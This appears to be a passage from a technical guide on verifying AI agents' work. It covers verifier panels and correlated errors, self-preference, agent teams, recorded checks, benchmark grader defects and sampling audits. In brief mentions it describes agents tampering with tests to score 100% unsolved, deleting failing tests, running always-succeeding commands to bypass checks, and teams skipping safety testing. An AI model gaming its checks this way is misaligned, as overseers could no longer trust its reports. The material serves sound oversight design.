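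Two results are enough for a rough estimate of where detection will level off. Suppose the verifier catches a share P₁ of the faults with one budget and P₂ with twice that budget. If detection follows the random-search curve up to some ceiling, then:

x = P₂/P₁ − 1

ceiling = P₁ / (1 − x)

With 50% of faults caught in 8 calls and 65% in 16, x is 0.30 and the ceiling is about 71%. Doubling the budget again to 32 calls should gain about six percentage points, and further increases almost nothing. The remaining 29% of faults need a different remedy, such as another kind of check or a better model. But the estimate is sensitive to chance. If 16 calls had caught 70%, the ceiling would be 83%, so the developer should confirm the estimate by running the test with 32 calls. The call counts in this calculation should exclude calls that only set up the environment, because they are not part of the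 search.

In a small test, detection can seem to level off before it actually does. If doubling the budget catches none of the 10 faults that the verifier still misses, the true detection rate for such faults at the doubled budget could be as high as 26%. The developer should also plot detection against budget separately for each fault type, because a budget large enough to find a wrong line in an edited file may be far too small to find a fault elsewhere in the repository.

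## Deciding how many verifiers to use and how to combine them

When a larger budget stops exposing new defects, a developer can add a second verifier. The second verifier helps more if it catches defects that the first one misses. The rule for settling disagreements also matters, because letting either verifier reject the work lowers the miss rate but raises the false alarm rate.

### Joint miss rates

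Suppose two verifiers each miss 30% of defects. If a miss by one has no bearing on whether the other misses the same defect, their misses are independent, and both miss 0.30 × 0.30, or 9%. If their misses are correlated, more defects get past both. For two verifiers with the same miss rate m and a correlation of ρ between their misses:

joint miss rate = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

With a correlation of 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%. With a correlation of 1, it is 30%, and the second verifier catches no errors that the first one missed.

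Verifiers' misses can be correlated even if the verifiers never communicate. Suppose half of the faults are easy and half are hard, and each of two verifiers catches every easy fault but independently misses 60% of the hard ones. Each verifier misses 30% of all faults, so if their misses were uncorrelated, both would miss the same fault 9% of the time. They actually do so 18% of the time, because all of their misses are on hard faults.

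The table compares rules for combining verdicts when each verifier misses 30% of defects and rejects 10% of sound work. In the correlated case, all the verifiers give a single shared verdict on half of the items and decide independently on the rest, which gives a correlation of 0.5.

| Rule | Misses, independent | False alarms, independent | Misses, correlated | False alarms, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
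| One verifier | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Two, either may reject | 9% | 19% | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| Three, any may reject | 3% | 27% | 16% | 19% |
| Three, majority decides | 22% | 3% | 26% | 6% |
| Three, all must agree to reject | 66% | 0.1% | 48% | 5% |

Requiring every verifier to approve, so that any one of them can reject a claim, suits work in which a miss is much more harmful than a false alarm. A majority vote mainly removes false alarms, so it is a poor remedy for a verifier that approves too much. In the correlated case, adding verifiers cannot bring the miss rate below 15%.

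Letting either verifier reject helps partly because it is stricter. Under the equal-width model, a single verifier strict enough to reject 14.5% of sound work would miss about 23% of defects. Using two correlated verifiers instead lowers that to 19.5%, which may not justify doubling the number of verifiers. If their misses are independent, the comparison is 18% for the single verifier against 9% for the pair, a much larger improvement.

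Running the same model several times is the easiest way to form a panel. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, had six copies of a model vote on each output and generated a new one if too few approved. In one task, an attacker tried to make a customer service bot reveal a password. The bot leaked it in 22% of unchecked replies and 3.2% of approved ones. On a maths problem, wrong answers fell from 62% to 15.6%.

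In the password task, the panel was no better than a single checker at catching leaks. It let through 32 of 168 leaks, or 19%, while individual checkers had approved 18% in an earlier sample. The vote did reduce false alarms, from about 5% of safe replies to 1 in 969. Watts and Sokol give the rule as at least four approvals out of six, although their predictions fit a rule of three. Under either rule, the panel would have let through at most 8% of leaks if the checkers' errors had been independent, so some leaks probably got past most of the copies. The exact rates matter less than the pattern, because the earlier sample contained only 11 leaks and the models were from the GPT-3.5 generation.

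### Second inspections by people

People who inspect the same items separately can be nearly independent. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), volunteers searched simulated mammograms for a letter E, which appeared in a tenth of the images. People working alone found 40% of the targets. Others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair, but saw none of their partner's marks. Together, each pair found an average of 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent people working at the solo rate. Pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 per 320 images compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

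Volunteers in pairs searched for about as long as those working alone, although they knew that only the pair's combined result counted. Their misses were probably close to independent because search is partly random, so one person may notice a letter in the noise that another overlooks.

In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. A script had actually marked every target in the first 240 images and none in the last 80. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for solo inspectors. Of these differences, only the one between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. On the last 80 images, second inspectors found 34% of the targets and solo inspectors found 36%, so seeing the marks did little measurable harm.

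Other studies that Cymek describes did find harm. When a highly reliable colleague had already checked a document, the second person spent less time on it and missed more errors. In a simulated chemical plant, people doing several tasks at once checked much less when they could see a reliable partner's results. But these pairs still found more defects than people working alone.

In breast cancer screening, a second reader adds less than independent readings would predict. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, double reading with discussion of disagreements raised the share of cancers detected from 63.9% to 68.6%. Two independent readers with the same skill would have detected 87% if either could refer a woman for tests. The gap is probably large because some cancers are barely visible or invisible on the images. The choice of second reader also mattered, since two specialised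 breast radiologists accounted for 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader found.

A second reader's additional detections can also come with more false alarms per detection than the first reader's. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, 21% of the women first readers recalled had cancer, compared with 13% of the extra women second readers recalled.

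Many screening programmes limit this drawback by having a third reader settle disagreements. De Vries and colleagues cite evidence that such arbitration reduces recalls with little loss of detection. Cooper and colleagues cite an English study in which double reading with arbitration found more cancers than single reading would have, and recalled fewer women. However, the cancers that only the second reader found were smaller and less aggressive, and doctors disagree about how much patients gain from finding them.

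In a test with the weapons inspectors, See found that using their confidence ratings to guide further inspections was neither an effective nor an efficient way to improve overall accuracy. Repeating only the inspections that the first inspector was unsure about is meant to save effort, but an inspector who overlooks a defect may be quite confident that the part is sound, in which case the part never gets a second inspection.

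### How often models make the same mistakes

Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority opinion of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. At that correlation, two verifiers that each miss 30% would have a joint miss rate of 17%.

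Kohli converts this correlation into an effective number of independent votes. For k judges with an average correlation of φ:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Weighting the votes by accuracy or estimating each judge's error rates closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

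*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found less overlap among ten open-weight judges, which were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. By Kohli's formula, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.21. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

Shared errors are a particular problem when one model is meant to catch another's confident mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary LLM judges with Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. The study took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of graded work, including essays and chatbot replies, and examined three LLM judges' verdicts on the same 84 items. The judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%.

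Judges that are all slightly harsh will often agree by chance, so the researchers also calculated how often each judge gave that wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and correct label. At those rates, about 50% of the verdicts would have matched if the errors had been independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, 86.5% of the verdicts matched, compared with 48% expected from independent errors. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 95% of Jev's confident errors.

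Some of these errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. Where several people had graded the work, they disagreed among themselves on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. People also disagreed about many of Kohli's sentence pairs. A defect that makes a test fail is less open to interpretation. In all three studies, the judges read the same text and ran nothing, so we can't infer from their results how often verifiers that choose their own checks would miss the same defects.

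Rao and Callison-Burch also tried a version of See's approach, keeping Jev's confident verdicts and sending the uncertain ones to an LLM judge. Jev's confidence helped identify its errors on most of the graded sets, but with the three original judges as the second stage, the best result was only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. The second judge was usually wrong on the same items. On most of the sets, though, the system matched the best LLM judge at less than half the cost.

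Better models may not solve the problem. Rao and Callison-Burch cite Goel and others (2025), who found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

### When the verifier and producer are the same model

A verifier built on the producer's model may repeat the producer's mistakes. It may also favour that model's output, a tendency that Zheng and colleagues called "self-enhancement bias" in their 2023 study of LLM judges. The two problems can look the same in ordinary use, but planting faults in the work helps to separate them. The producer didn't make the planted faults, so if the verifier misses more of them in its own model's work than in another model's, favouritism is the more likely cause.

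One model's work may simply be harder to check, so the test needs two models, A and B, each verifying planted faults in both models' work:

self-preference = (A's miss rate on A's work + B's on B's − A's on B's − B's on A's) / 2

Suppose model A misses 40% of the faults in its own work and 30% in model B's, while B misses 35% in its own work and 25% in A's. Each model's miss rate is 10 percentage points higher on its own work than on the other's. Using different models as producer and verifier would avoid these extra 10 points, but not the mistakes the two models share.

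### A panel that could not approve anything

A panel can also fail because of the software that combines its verdicts. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that searched for a proof of an open problem in coding theory. The problem is to find the largest fraction of a two-way exchange that an adversary can erase while the message still gets through. Mathematicians knew that this limit was at least 3/5 and at most 2/3. When the system produced a claimed solution, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed it, and all three had to approve.

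Twelve attempts reached the panel, and none received three approvals. But 10 of the 36 reviews, all from the Claude verifier, contained no mathematical judgement. In eight of these, the software could not read a verdict from the verifier's reply, and in the other two there was an error connecting to the model. The software recorded each failure as a rejection and gave the operators no warning, so 10 of the 12 attempts could not be approved whatever the other two verifiers decided.

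The panel's disagreements were still useful. In three events, Gemini approved an attempt that GPT rejected, so a system with Gemini as its only verifier would have announced a solution three times. Each of these attempts claimed that the limit was exactly 2/3, and Gemini described one as "mathematically rigorous, complete". Self-preference may have contributed, because Gemini had produced ten of the twelve attempts, including at least one of the three it approved.

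The sample is small, with one problem, three runs and twelve events. No expert examined the three disputed attempts, so some of GPT's rejections may not have been for good reasons. A second review of the same attempts by Gemini might also have blocked some of the approvals, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

Even a small sample of the technical failures is informative, because the software's rules show the cause. Counting a verifier's failure to return a verdict as a rejection keeps unchecked work from getting through. But when every verifier must approve, one broken verifier blocks everything, and it looks as if a careful panel had rejected bad work. If three verifiers each fail independently 5% of the time, the panel will block about 14% of items for that reason alone.

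Storing verifier failures as rejections also spoils a test with planted faults, because a verifier that crashed every time would appear to catch every fault. The software should record "no verdict" instead, as it should when a verifier runs out of tokens, and report the share of missing verdicts separately for each verifier. It can then ask the verifier again and, if that fails, pass the item to a substitute or a person. The work stays unapproved in the meantime, but the producer shouldn't receive an unexplained rejection, which could lead it to change sound work.

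The rejections in this system caused another problem. The software extracted mathematical statements from proofs and reviews and stored them in a library for later attempts. Of the 93 statements added, 24 came from reviews of rejected proofs. One was a correction of a proof's arithmetic ("gives p = 4/9, not 5/8"), which the library presented as an established result. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether these statements misled later attempts, but 12% of the library's answers cited at least one of them. A system that reuses its verifiers' comments should record which work each comment was about and whether the panel rejected that work.

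### Responsibility in teams of agents

Adding agents can also leave a check undone because none of them treats it as its job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and first studied it in bystanders who failed to help in an emergency when others were present. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for it in teams of Claude models. They built on *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), in which Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that teams met business goals better than single agents but behaved less safely.

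In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Either a single agent did the whole job or a manager divided it among eight coders. With the model Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

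Teams tested the complete program less often, noticed harmful results less often and were less likely to fix the ones they noticed. Across the five models, the estimated gap between single agents and teams shrank from 24 points to 4 after the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours. This fits diffusion of responsibility, but another model had labelled the behaviours from the logs with access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently only for Opus 4.7.

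The researchers then tried several remedies:

| Change to the team | Effect |
|---|---|
| A reviewer must approve each coder's part | Unreliable, whether the reviewer was a separate agent, another coder or the manager |
| The same reviews, with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system | Unreliable |
| A group chat | Partial improvement for two models on sepsis, unreliable on news |
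| Every coder is responsible for overall safety | Did not close the gap on sepsis |
| One coder is the safety lead, with authority to change any file | Helped most models on sepsis, inconsistent on news |
| The manager writes a safety specification for everyone | Modest and inconsistent |
| A safety lead and a specification together | The most reliable, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on news |

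The failure of the reviews matters most for verification. Each reviewer had to approve one coder's part, and approving all eight parts does not establish that the whole program works. The specification seems to have helped in a different way from the safety lead, by making the agents' decisions more cautious without making them test the program more often.

The study measured how agents balanced two conflicting goals, not how many planted faults verifiers missed, and it covered only Claude models. Some evidence suggests that merely mentioning other agents can affect a model. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that models that were told about peers, but exchanged no messages with them, shifted from independent reasoning to compliance at about two peers. But going along with others' answers is a different failure from leaving a test to someone else.

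Human teams show a similar contrast between sharing a task and dividing it. Cymek's paired volunteers each had to search every image and kept up their effort, whereas the coders in the agent teams each had one part, and often nobody tested the whole. People also tend to slack off more when nobody can identify their contribution, which suggests making each person accountable. For the agents, giving one named agent authority over the whole worked better than telling all of them they were responsible. An agent has no reputation to protect, so naming a lead probably helped because it made the complete test part of one agent's assignment.

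For the fix to the date-reading program, a developer might have one verifier read the code, another read the tests and a third check the documentation. All three could be right to approve their parts while the program still fails to start. The developer should therefore explicitly assign one verifier to run the finished program and check that it does what the user asked. That verifier should be able to reject the program even if the others approve.

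### Testing whether another verifier is worth adding

A developer can measure the benefit of a second verifier by giving both verifiers the same planted faults and sound items. Suppose the first verifier misses 60 of 200 faults. The second also misses 60, but it catches 24 of those the first missed. Together they miss 36 faults, or 18%. If their misses had been independent, the second verifier would have caught about 42 of the first one's 60 misses. The developer should compare the 24 extra catches, and the false alarms that come with them, with the results of running the first verifier again, giving it a larger budget or making its threshold stricter.

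A second verifier with different evidence is more promising than another model reading the same text. In the test on internet standards, Gemini could catch nearly everything that a lookup in the incomplete record missed. One verifier might run the existing tests while another writes new ones from the user's request. The verifiers should work without seeing each other's verdicts, unlike the second-tier chair in RI-Bench, who almost always repeated the first chair's recommendation. A panel may also help before the review by agreeing on which requirements ordinary code can check.

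Running verifiers in sequence saves money without changing the result. If either of two verifiers can reject an item, the second needs to review only what the first approved. If the majority of three decides, the third is needed only when the first two disagree. With the independent verifiers in the table and 5% of the work defective, the first two disagree on about 19% of items, so each item takes an average of 2.2 reviews instead of 3.

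When two verifiers disagree, a third can test the disputed claim instead of only voting on it. If one verifier rejects the date fix because it fails on 29 February and the other approves it, the third should run the program on that date. The result settles the disagreement better than another opinion would, and it keeps a mistaken majority from outvoting the verifier that found the defect.

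## Making approval depend on a recorded check

Running the program on 29 February replaces the verifiers' opinions with a measurement. Factories do the same with gauges. A go/no-go gauge for a drilled hole is a pin with a slightly different diameter at each end. The hole passes if the thin end fits and the thick end doesn't, so the inspector doesn't have to judge it by eye. A developer can likewise require a verifier to record a check whose result supports a claim before approving it.

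### Gauges and devices that stop the line

Some factory devices also stop production when they detect a fault. Graban's *Excerpts on Mistake-Proofing from “Lean Hospitals”* traces the idea to a loom invented by Sakichi Toyoda, which stopped automatically when a thread broke. The Japanese engineer Shigeo Shingo called such devices "poka-yoke", or mistake-proofing. By his definition, the device inspects every item and doesn't depend on the operator's attention (quoted in Stadnicka and Antonelli, 2024, *Classification graph of Poka-Yoke techniques for industrial applications*).

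The reported drops in defects are large, but they come from success stories without comparison groups. *Attributes of Mistake-Proofing*, part of Grout's *Mistake-Proofing the Design of Health Care Processes* (2007), credits the method with cutting defects at one company, TRW, from 288 to 2 per million, and omitted parts at another, DE-STA-CO, from 800 to 10 per million. Stadnicka and Antonelli, who examined 139 devices in 24 companies, point out that it isn't always possible to say how many defects a device prevented when there are no parts made without it for comparison. The devices are also cheap. Among 112 examples that Shingo published, the median cost was about $100 in 1986 prices.

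They rate a physical barrier that stops the process as the most effective kind of device, followed by a barrier that the operator can override, then a warning light or sound. A written procedure is among the weakest. They based these ratings on assumptions, not defect counts. The ratings still suggest that code that withholds approval until a test result exists, which acts as a barrier, would be more effective than an instruction to run the tests, which is only a written procedure.

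People sometimes get around barriers. Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2017) note in *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* that hospital staff often don't use barcode medication systems as intended. A verifier could similarly get around a required check by running a command that always succeeds.

Requiring a recorded check also prevents only some misses. Suppose a verifier approves 30% of items without a check and catches 90% of the defects in the rest. It misses 37% of defects (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10), and requiring a check every time would lower that to 10%. The check also has to fit the claim. The terminal agents that Luo and colleagues studied already checked nearly all their solutions and still missed many errors, so a rule that merely required some check would have changed almost nothing for them.

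### From a claim to a verdict

*Agent-as-a-Verifier*, a design from November 2026, tries to ensure both. It divides the work among six model roles under the control of an ordinary program, and none of the models can award a pass. For the fix to the date-reading program, it would work like this:

1. An extractor lists the claims in the producer's log and final answer, and notes which depend on which. A program adds an entry for each recorded command and its output. The list might contain the claim "all tests pass", a command that tested only one file, and a final claim that the delivered program does what the user asked.
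2. A compiler turns each claim into conditions that a check can test. For the final claim, it receives only the task and basic information about the files as they were before the run. Because it never sees the producer's log, answer or finished files, the producer can't narrow the goal to passing the tests it happened to run.
3. A critic looks for a situation in which every condition holds but the claim is false, or the claim is true but a condition fails. If the only condition for "all tests pass" is that no test fails, the critic might object that the producer could have deleted the failing tests. The system then revises the conditions. A claim that still faces an objection after four rounds stays unverified.
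4. For each condition, one model proposes a check, another runs it on a captured copy of the finished work, and a third reviews whether the check was sufficient and ran as intended. The reviewer can order up to three reruns.
5. Fixed code combines the reviewed results into a verdict.

The code treats a crash differently from a failed test:

| What happens when the verifier runs the full test suite | Recorded result | Status of "all tests pass" |
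|---|---|---|
| Every test runs and passes | Holds | Verified |
| Three tests fail | Refuted | Refuted |
| The tests need a network connection that the copy lacks | Unavailable | Partial, if the other conditions hold |
| The test runner crashes | Failed | Unverified |

The crash counts neither for the work nor against it, unlike in the panel that stored technical failures as rejections.

If the verifier refutes "all tests pass", the delivered fix doesn't automatically fail, because the three tests may have been failing before the producer began, for reasons unrelated to dates. The verdict on the fix depends on the conditions the compiler drew from the task. If one condition requires tests that passed before to still pass, and the producer broke one, the fix fails. The code also does not verify a delivered result from the log alone, and it accepts a refutation only if the evidence is conclusive.

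### Results and cost

The researchers tested the design on five recorded runs of each of 89 command-line tasks. For 36 tasks, some runs had passed the official tests and others had failed, so the choice of run mattered. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* ranked a passing run first in 30 of the 36. A verifier that used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to score the transcripts ranked a passing run first in 24. Its scores did little to distinguish the runs, since 139 of the 180 were between 0.45 and 0.55.

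The advantage may be smaller than these figures suggest. The same scoring method had reached about 28 of 36 with a different model and finer-grained scores. The study also gave a verifier credit if a passing run tied for first place, which favours verifiers that sort runs into a few grades over those that give each run its own score. The two methods also had unequal computing budgets. Checking one run took tens of minutes, while a standard coding agent could produce a run in about three. The scoring method needed about five comparisons per task, each lasting seconds.

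In another test, the verifier sent its refutations to an agent that was still working. The agent solved 73 of 87 command-line tasks with the verifier and 63 without it, but took about ten times as long with it. It solved 16 tasks only with the verifier and 6 only without it, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 5% of the time. On a mathematics problem, the agent's first answer differed from the correct one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for an ordinary numerical comparison to detect. The verifier refuted the answer by analysis, and the agent corrected it.

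The six tasks on which the verifier chose wrongly show where the design is weak. In two, it verified a failing run because its checks relied on files that the agent had produced. In another two, it rejected the only passing run because it read a requirement too literally. In the last two, it could not run the decisive checks.

A stronger model solves only some of these problems. In one task, the agent had to find the document that ranked fifth in similarity to a query. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the verifier confirmed the answer by checking it against the agent's own ranking, which was wrong. With the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra in every role, the verifier declined to confirm it. But with either model, the verifier approved a database recovery by comparing it with the agent's own repaired database, and rejected a correct video program because it imported a standard Python module that the task hadn't mentioned.

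### Which claims code can settle

Someone has to decide which conditions ordinary code can test and which need judgement. A rule that a company must keep its logs for 24 months needs only a comparison of dates, but no code can settle whether a disclosure is "adequate". Some rules need both, such as a requirement that a firm disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can count the days, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement.

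In October, Rhodes (2026, *Not Self-Decidable*) tested whether models can tell conditions that a fixed procedure could settle from those that need judgement. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 sorted 832 conditions. They agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but often disagreed on conditions taken from financial guidance and the EU AI Act.

The rules of a working credit agent contained 73 conditions, of which 24 needed judgement. All four models assigned too much to code. Opus assigned 29% of the 24 to code, Llama 46%, Sonnet 62% and GPT-4o 71%. A newer reasoning model assigned 92%.

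With 24 conditions, each percentage has a 95% range about 35 points wide. Of the 24, 20 came from rules that the credit agent's developers graded with both code and judgement, and Rhodes counted them as needing judgement. But the direction of the error matters, because a condition wrongly assigned to code never reaches a judge. One rule forbade the agent from setting the field `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. Code could easily read that field, but the agent writes it, so the check would only confirm the agent's own account.

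All four models assigned the same 41 conditions to code, but 7 of these needed judgement, so agreement among the models was not a sufficient safeguard. Rhodes also tried accepting a check if it matched a model judge's verdicts. A match showed that the check could reproduce the judge's answers, but not that code could decide whether the condition was met.

The remedy was to test the behaviour of each check instead. A model writes the check, and the system uses it only if it passes these tests:

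- It doesn't simply hand the whole question back to a model.
- It reads data that the agent cannot write.
- Changing the data it reads can change its verdict.
- Rewording the record without changing the facts leaves its verdict the same.

If a check fails any of these tests, the condition goes to a judge. On 36 artificial records of the credit agent's actions, 20 checks passed, 3 of which covered conditions that needed judgement. So 85% of the accepted conditions were suitable for code, compared with 83% of those the models agreed on and 67% of all 73. With 20 conditions, the true figure could be from 64% to 95%, so the study doesn't show that the tests select better than agreement does. The tests also left many more conditions for the judge than agreement did. And a check can pass every test while covering only part of a rule, as happened with one three-clause rule.

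The tests are still cheap to apply to individual claims. For "all tests pass", the developer can break the program on purpose and confirm that the check now rejects it. The check should run the tests itself instead of reading a results file that the producer could edit. Other claims about the date fix divide as follows:

| Claim | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| The producer did not change the existing tests | Code that compares them with a copy from before the run |
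| The program reads 29 February correctly | Code, once someone has stated the right output |
| The error message for an invalid date is clear | Judgement |
| The new tests are adequate | Judgement, though code can list the lines that the tests never run |

### Checks that accept defective work

Even when code can settle a claim in principle, the code may be wrong. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) audited the official checks of several benchmarks by giving them work known to be right or wrong. The table shows defects they confirmed by running the checks.

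| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Defects found |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 accepted wrong work or rejected correct work |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 146 | 24 accepted an agent that did nothing on the database comparison; 33 others accepted work with a step missing or a value slightly off |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 106 | 36 gave full marks to a correct patch with one section removed |
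| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 accepted output that broke a requirement |

In Agents' Last Exam, one task was to sort customer transactions into a database. The check compared only five totals, so it gave full marks to a database that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". Another check searched an analysis script for certain patterns but never ran it, and passed a solution that had replaced the survival times with random numbers.

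Checks with too few test cases have the same weakness. The program mentioned earlier that broke its task's stated acceptance condition had to compute the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix. The benchmark's two correctness tests both reset the random number generator to the same starting point, so they tested the same single matrix of each size. A speed test generated 100 more matrices of each size but did not check the answers. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* tried 4,083 matrices and found one on which the program failed.

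Some checks rely on a report that an action was completed instead of checking the result. In MedAgentBench, a benchmark of clinical tasks, a tool reports writing to a patient's record but never does so, and the grader uses that report as its evidence. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) identifies this defect but does not link it to any particular published score.

The program that reads the test output can also misreport the results. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) excluded 35 Terminal-Bench tasks because the original software counted skipped tests as passes. A check of the claim "all tests pass" should therefore confirm how many tests ran.

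A producer may tamper with a check as well. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving any tasks. The official tests ran in an environment that the agent could modify, and the software trusted their output. The verifier should run its checks on a copy of the work, using test files and tools that the producer could not have changed.

### Checks that reject sound work

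When AI agents write the checks themselves, they more often reject valid work than accept invalid work. Yin and colleagues asked 19 models to write a check for each of 222 tasks, given the task's instructions and environment. They ran the checks on 4,993 hidden examples of valid and invalid work. Depending on the model, the checks accepted 21% to 70% of the valid work and rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid work. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall result, accepting 67% of the valid work and rejecting 95% of the invalid work.

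Most of the false alarms behind these averages came from checks that rejected everything, rather than from all the checks being somewhat too strict. In a separate set of 222 checks by GPT-6 Astra, between 68 and 75 rejected every example, depending on the settings, and these accounted for 93% to 96% of the false alarms. Testing each check on a single correct solution would have identified the ones that rejected everything. Loosening the other checks would have prevented very few false alarms.

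In one banking task, the check rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted tools left out a harmless query the agent was allowed to make. In a shopping task, the check identified office items by keywords, missed the headphones, and again rejected all nine valid solutions.

The models had tested their checks, but not well enough to find these mistakes. Yin and colleagues traced 16 faulty checks to requirements that the model had added without justification. In eight cases, the model had tested the check only on solutions that happened to meet the added requirement, and in the other eight it had never seen a correct solution pass. The researchers picked these cases to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each problem is.

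Zhang and colleagues found that the checks their own system wrote were also too strict, accepting only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench. Many of the official checks were too lenient.

### Testing the check first

A developer can catch many of these faults by testing a new check, like a new verifier, on work whose quality is known. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, requires each check to accept a reference solution and reject deliberately flawed work. Where a task has several valid solutions, the check must accept the alternatives too. People label the examples before the check runs, so its verdicts can't influence the labels. After repairs, the checks accepted all 96 reference solutions in a random sample and all 85 alternatives. They also rejected all of the flawed work, but that work consisted only of empty deliveries and reports without the promised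 files, so the result is little evidence that the checks catch subtler flaws.

For the date fix, the check should accept the correct program and a correct program written differently. It should reject the original program, one with a planted leap-year fault, and one whose tests the producer has deleted. If the test runner crashes, the check should return no verdict.

A check that rejects work may itself be wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found 28 defects in the checks for its own programming tasks, and its researchers had at first blamed the model for all but one of them. They now investigate a check whenever several independently written programs give the same answer but it differs from the supposedly correct one. They also solve each task the way its instructions describe, to confirm that the required accuracy is achievable. One of their checks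 was instead too easy, and gave full marks for a fluid simulation to a 134-line program that evaluated formulas printed in the instructions without simulating anything.

Even a formal specification, which states requirements precisely enough for a computer to check a proof, can be impossible to satisfy. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for formally verified software, lets an agent submit a machine-checked proof that no program could meet a requirement, or that the requirements contradict one another. The benchmark's designers can then correct the specification instead of recording the agent's failure.

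### What a recorded check can't settle

A check tests only the requirements that someone has written down. *Attributes of Mistake-Proofing* likewise warns that mistake-proofing devices in factories can't block events that nobody anticipated. A model that writes the checks may also lack a rule it needs. In a task from *Veritas*, a customer with silver membership wanted to use all of the free baggage allowance on a basic-economy flight. The model had access to past bookings but not to the airline's policy. None of the past basic-economy bookings included a bag, so the model's check required zero bags and rejected a correct booking with one. When the researchers supplied a library of rules from other tasks, the same model wrote a check that accepted the booking.

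Code can confirm that an error message appears, but not that a confused user would find it helpful. When a verifier judges a claim like helpfulness, it can record its evidence, such as the exact message and the input that produced it, so that a person can disagree. It should label the result as a judgement, because a "pass" listed beside executed tests looks like a measurement.

Some checks can settle a claim only if the verifier already knows the right answer. In another task from *Veritas*, the agent had to predict certain positions in six protein sequences. Two checks relied on guessed positions and rejected the only correct answer. Checks written by the researchers' system tested only the format and a basic chemical requirement, so they accepted the correct answer but would also accept many wrong ones. These checks are more useful if the verifier reports that they tested the form of the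 answer and not its accuracy.

Other claims depend on a state that the verifier can't reproduce. In one task that *Agent-as-a-Verifier* got wrong, the decisive check needed an image-recognition model that could not run in the isolated copy. Zhang and colleagues tried to confirm 70 suspected defects in Agents' Last Exam by running counterexamples, but 31 attempts were inconclusive because even the reference solution did not get full marks in their set-up. In ordinary use, a test may depend on a live service that has since changed, or repeating an action may do harm. If a verifier checks the claim "I emailed the customer" by running the same command again, it will send a second email. It should instead look for the message in the mail server's log, which the producer can't edit, and leave the claim unverified if it can't access that log.

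## Sampling approved work to audit the verifier

A verifier that records a check for every claim will still approve some defective work, because checks can be too narrow or wrong. Planting faults shows how many known defects the verifier misses, but finding out how many real defects get through requires rechecking approved work. Rechecking every item would take a lot of effort, so a person, a program or another model can audit a random sample.

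### How acceptance sampling works

Factories use acceptance sampling to decide whether to accept a whole batch after inspecting part of it. *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?*, a page in the handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, describes the simplest plan. An inspector draws a random sample of size n and rejects the batch if the number of defective items exceeds c, the acceptance number. For a verifier, a batch might be all the fixes it approved in a week, and rejecting the batch would mean rechecking every fix.

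If a share p of a large batch is defective, the chance of accepting the batch is:

P(accept) = sum over d from 0 to c of C(n, d) × p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d)

C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d items from n. The plan's operating characteristic curve plots the chance that a batch passes against its defect rate. When the plan allows no defects in the sample, the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n. With a sample of 50, a batch with 5% defects passes 0.95^50, or 7.7%, of the time.

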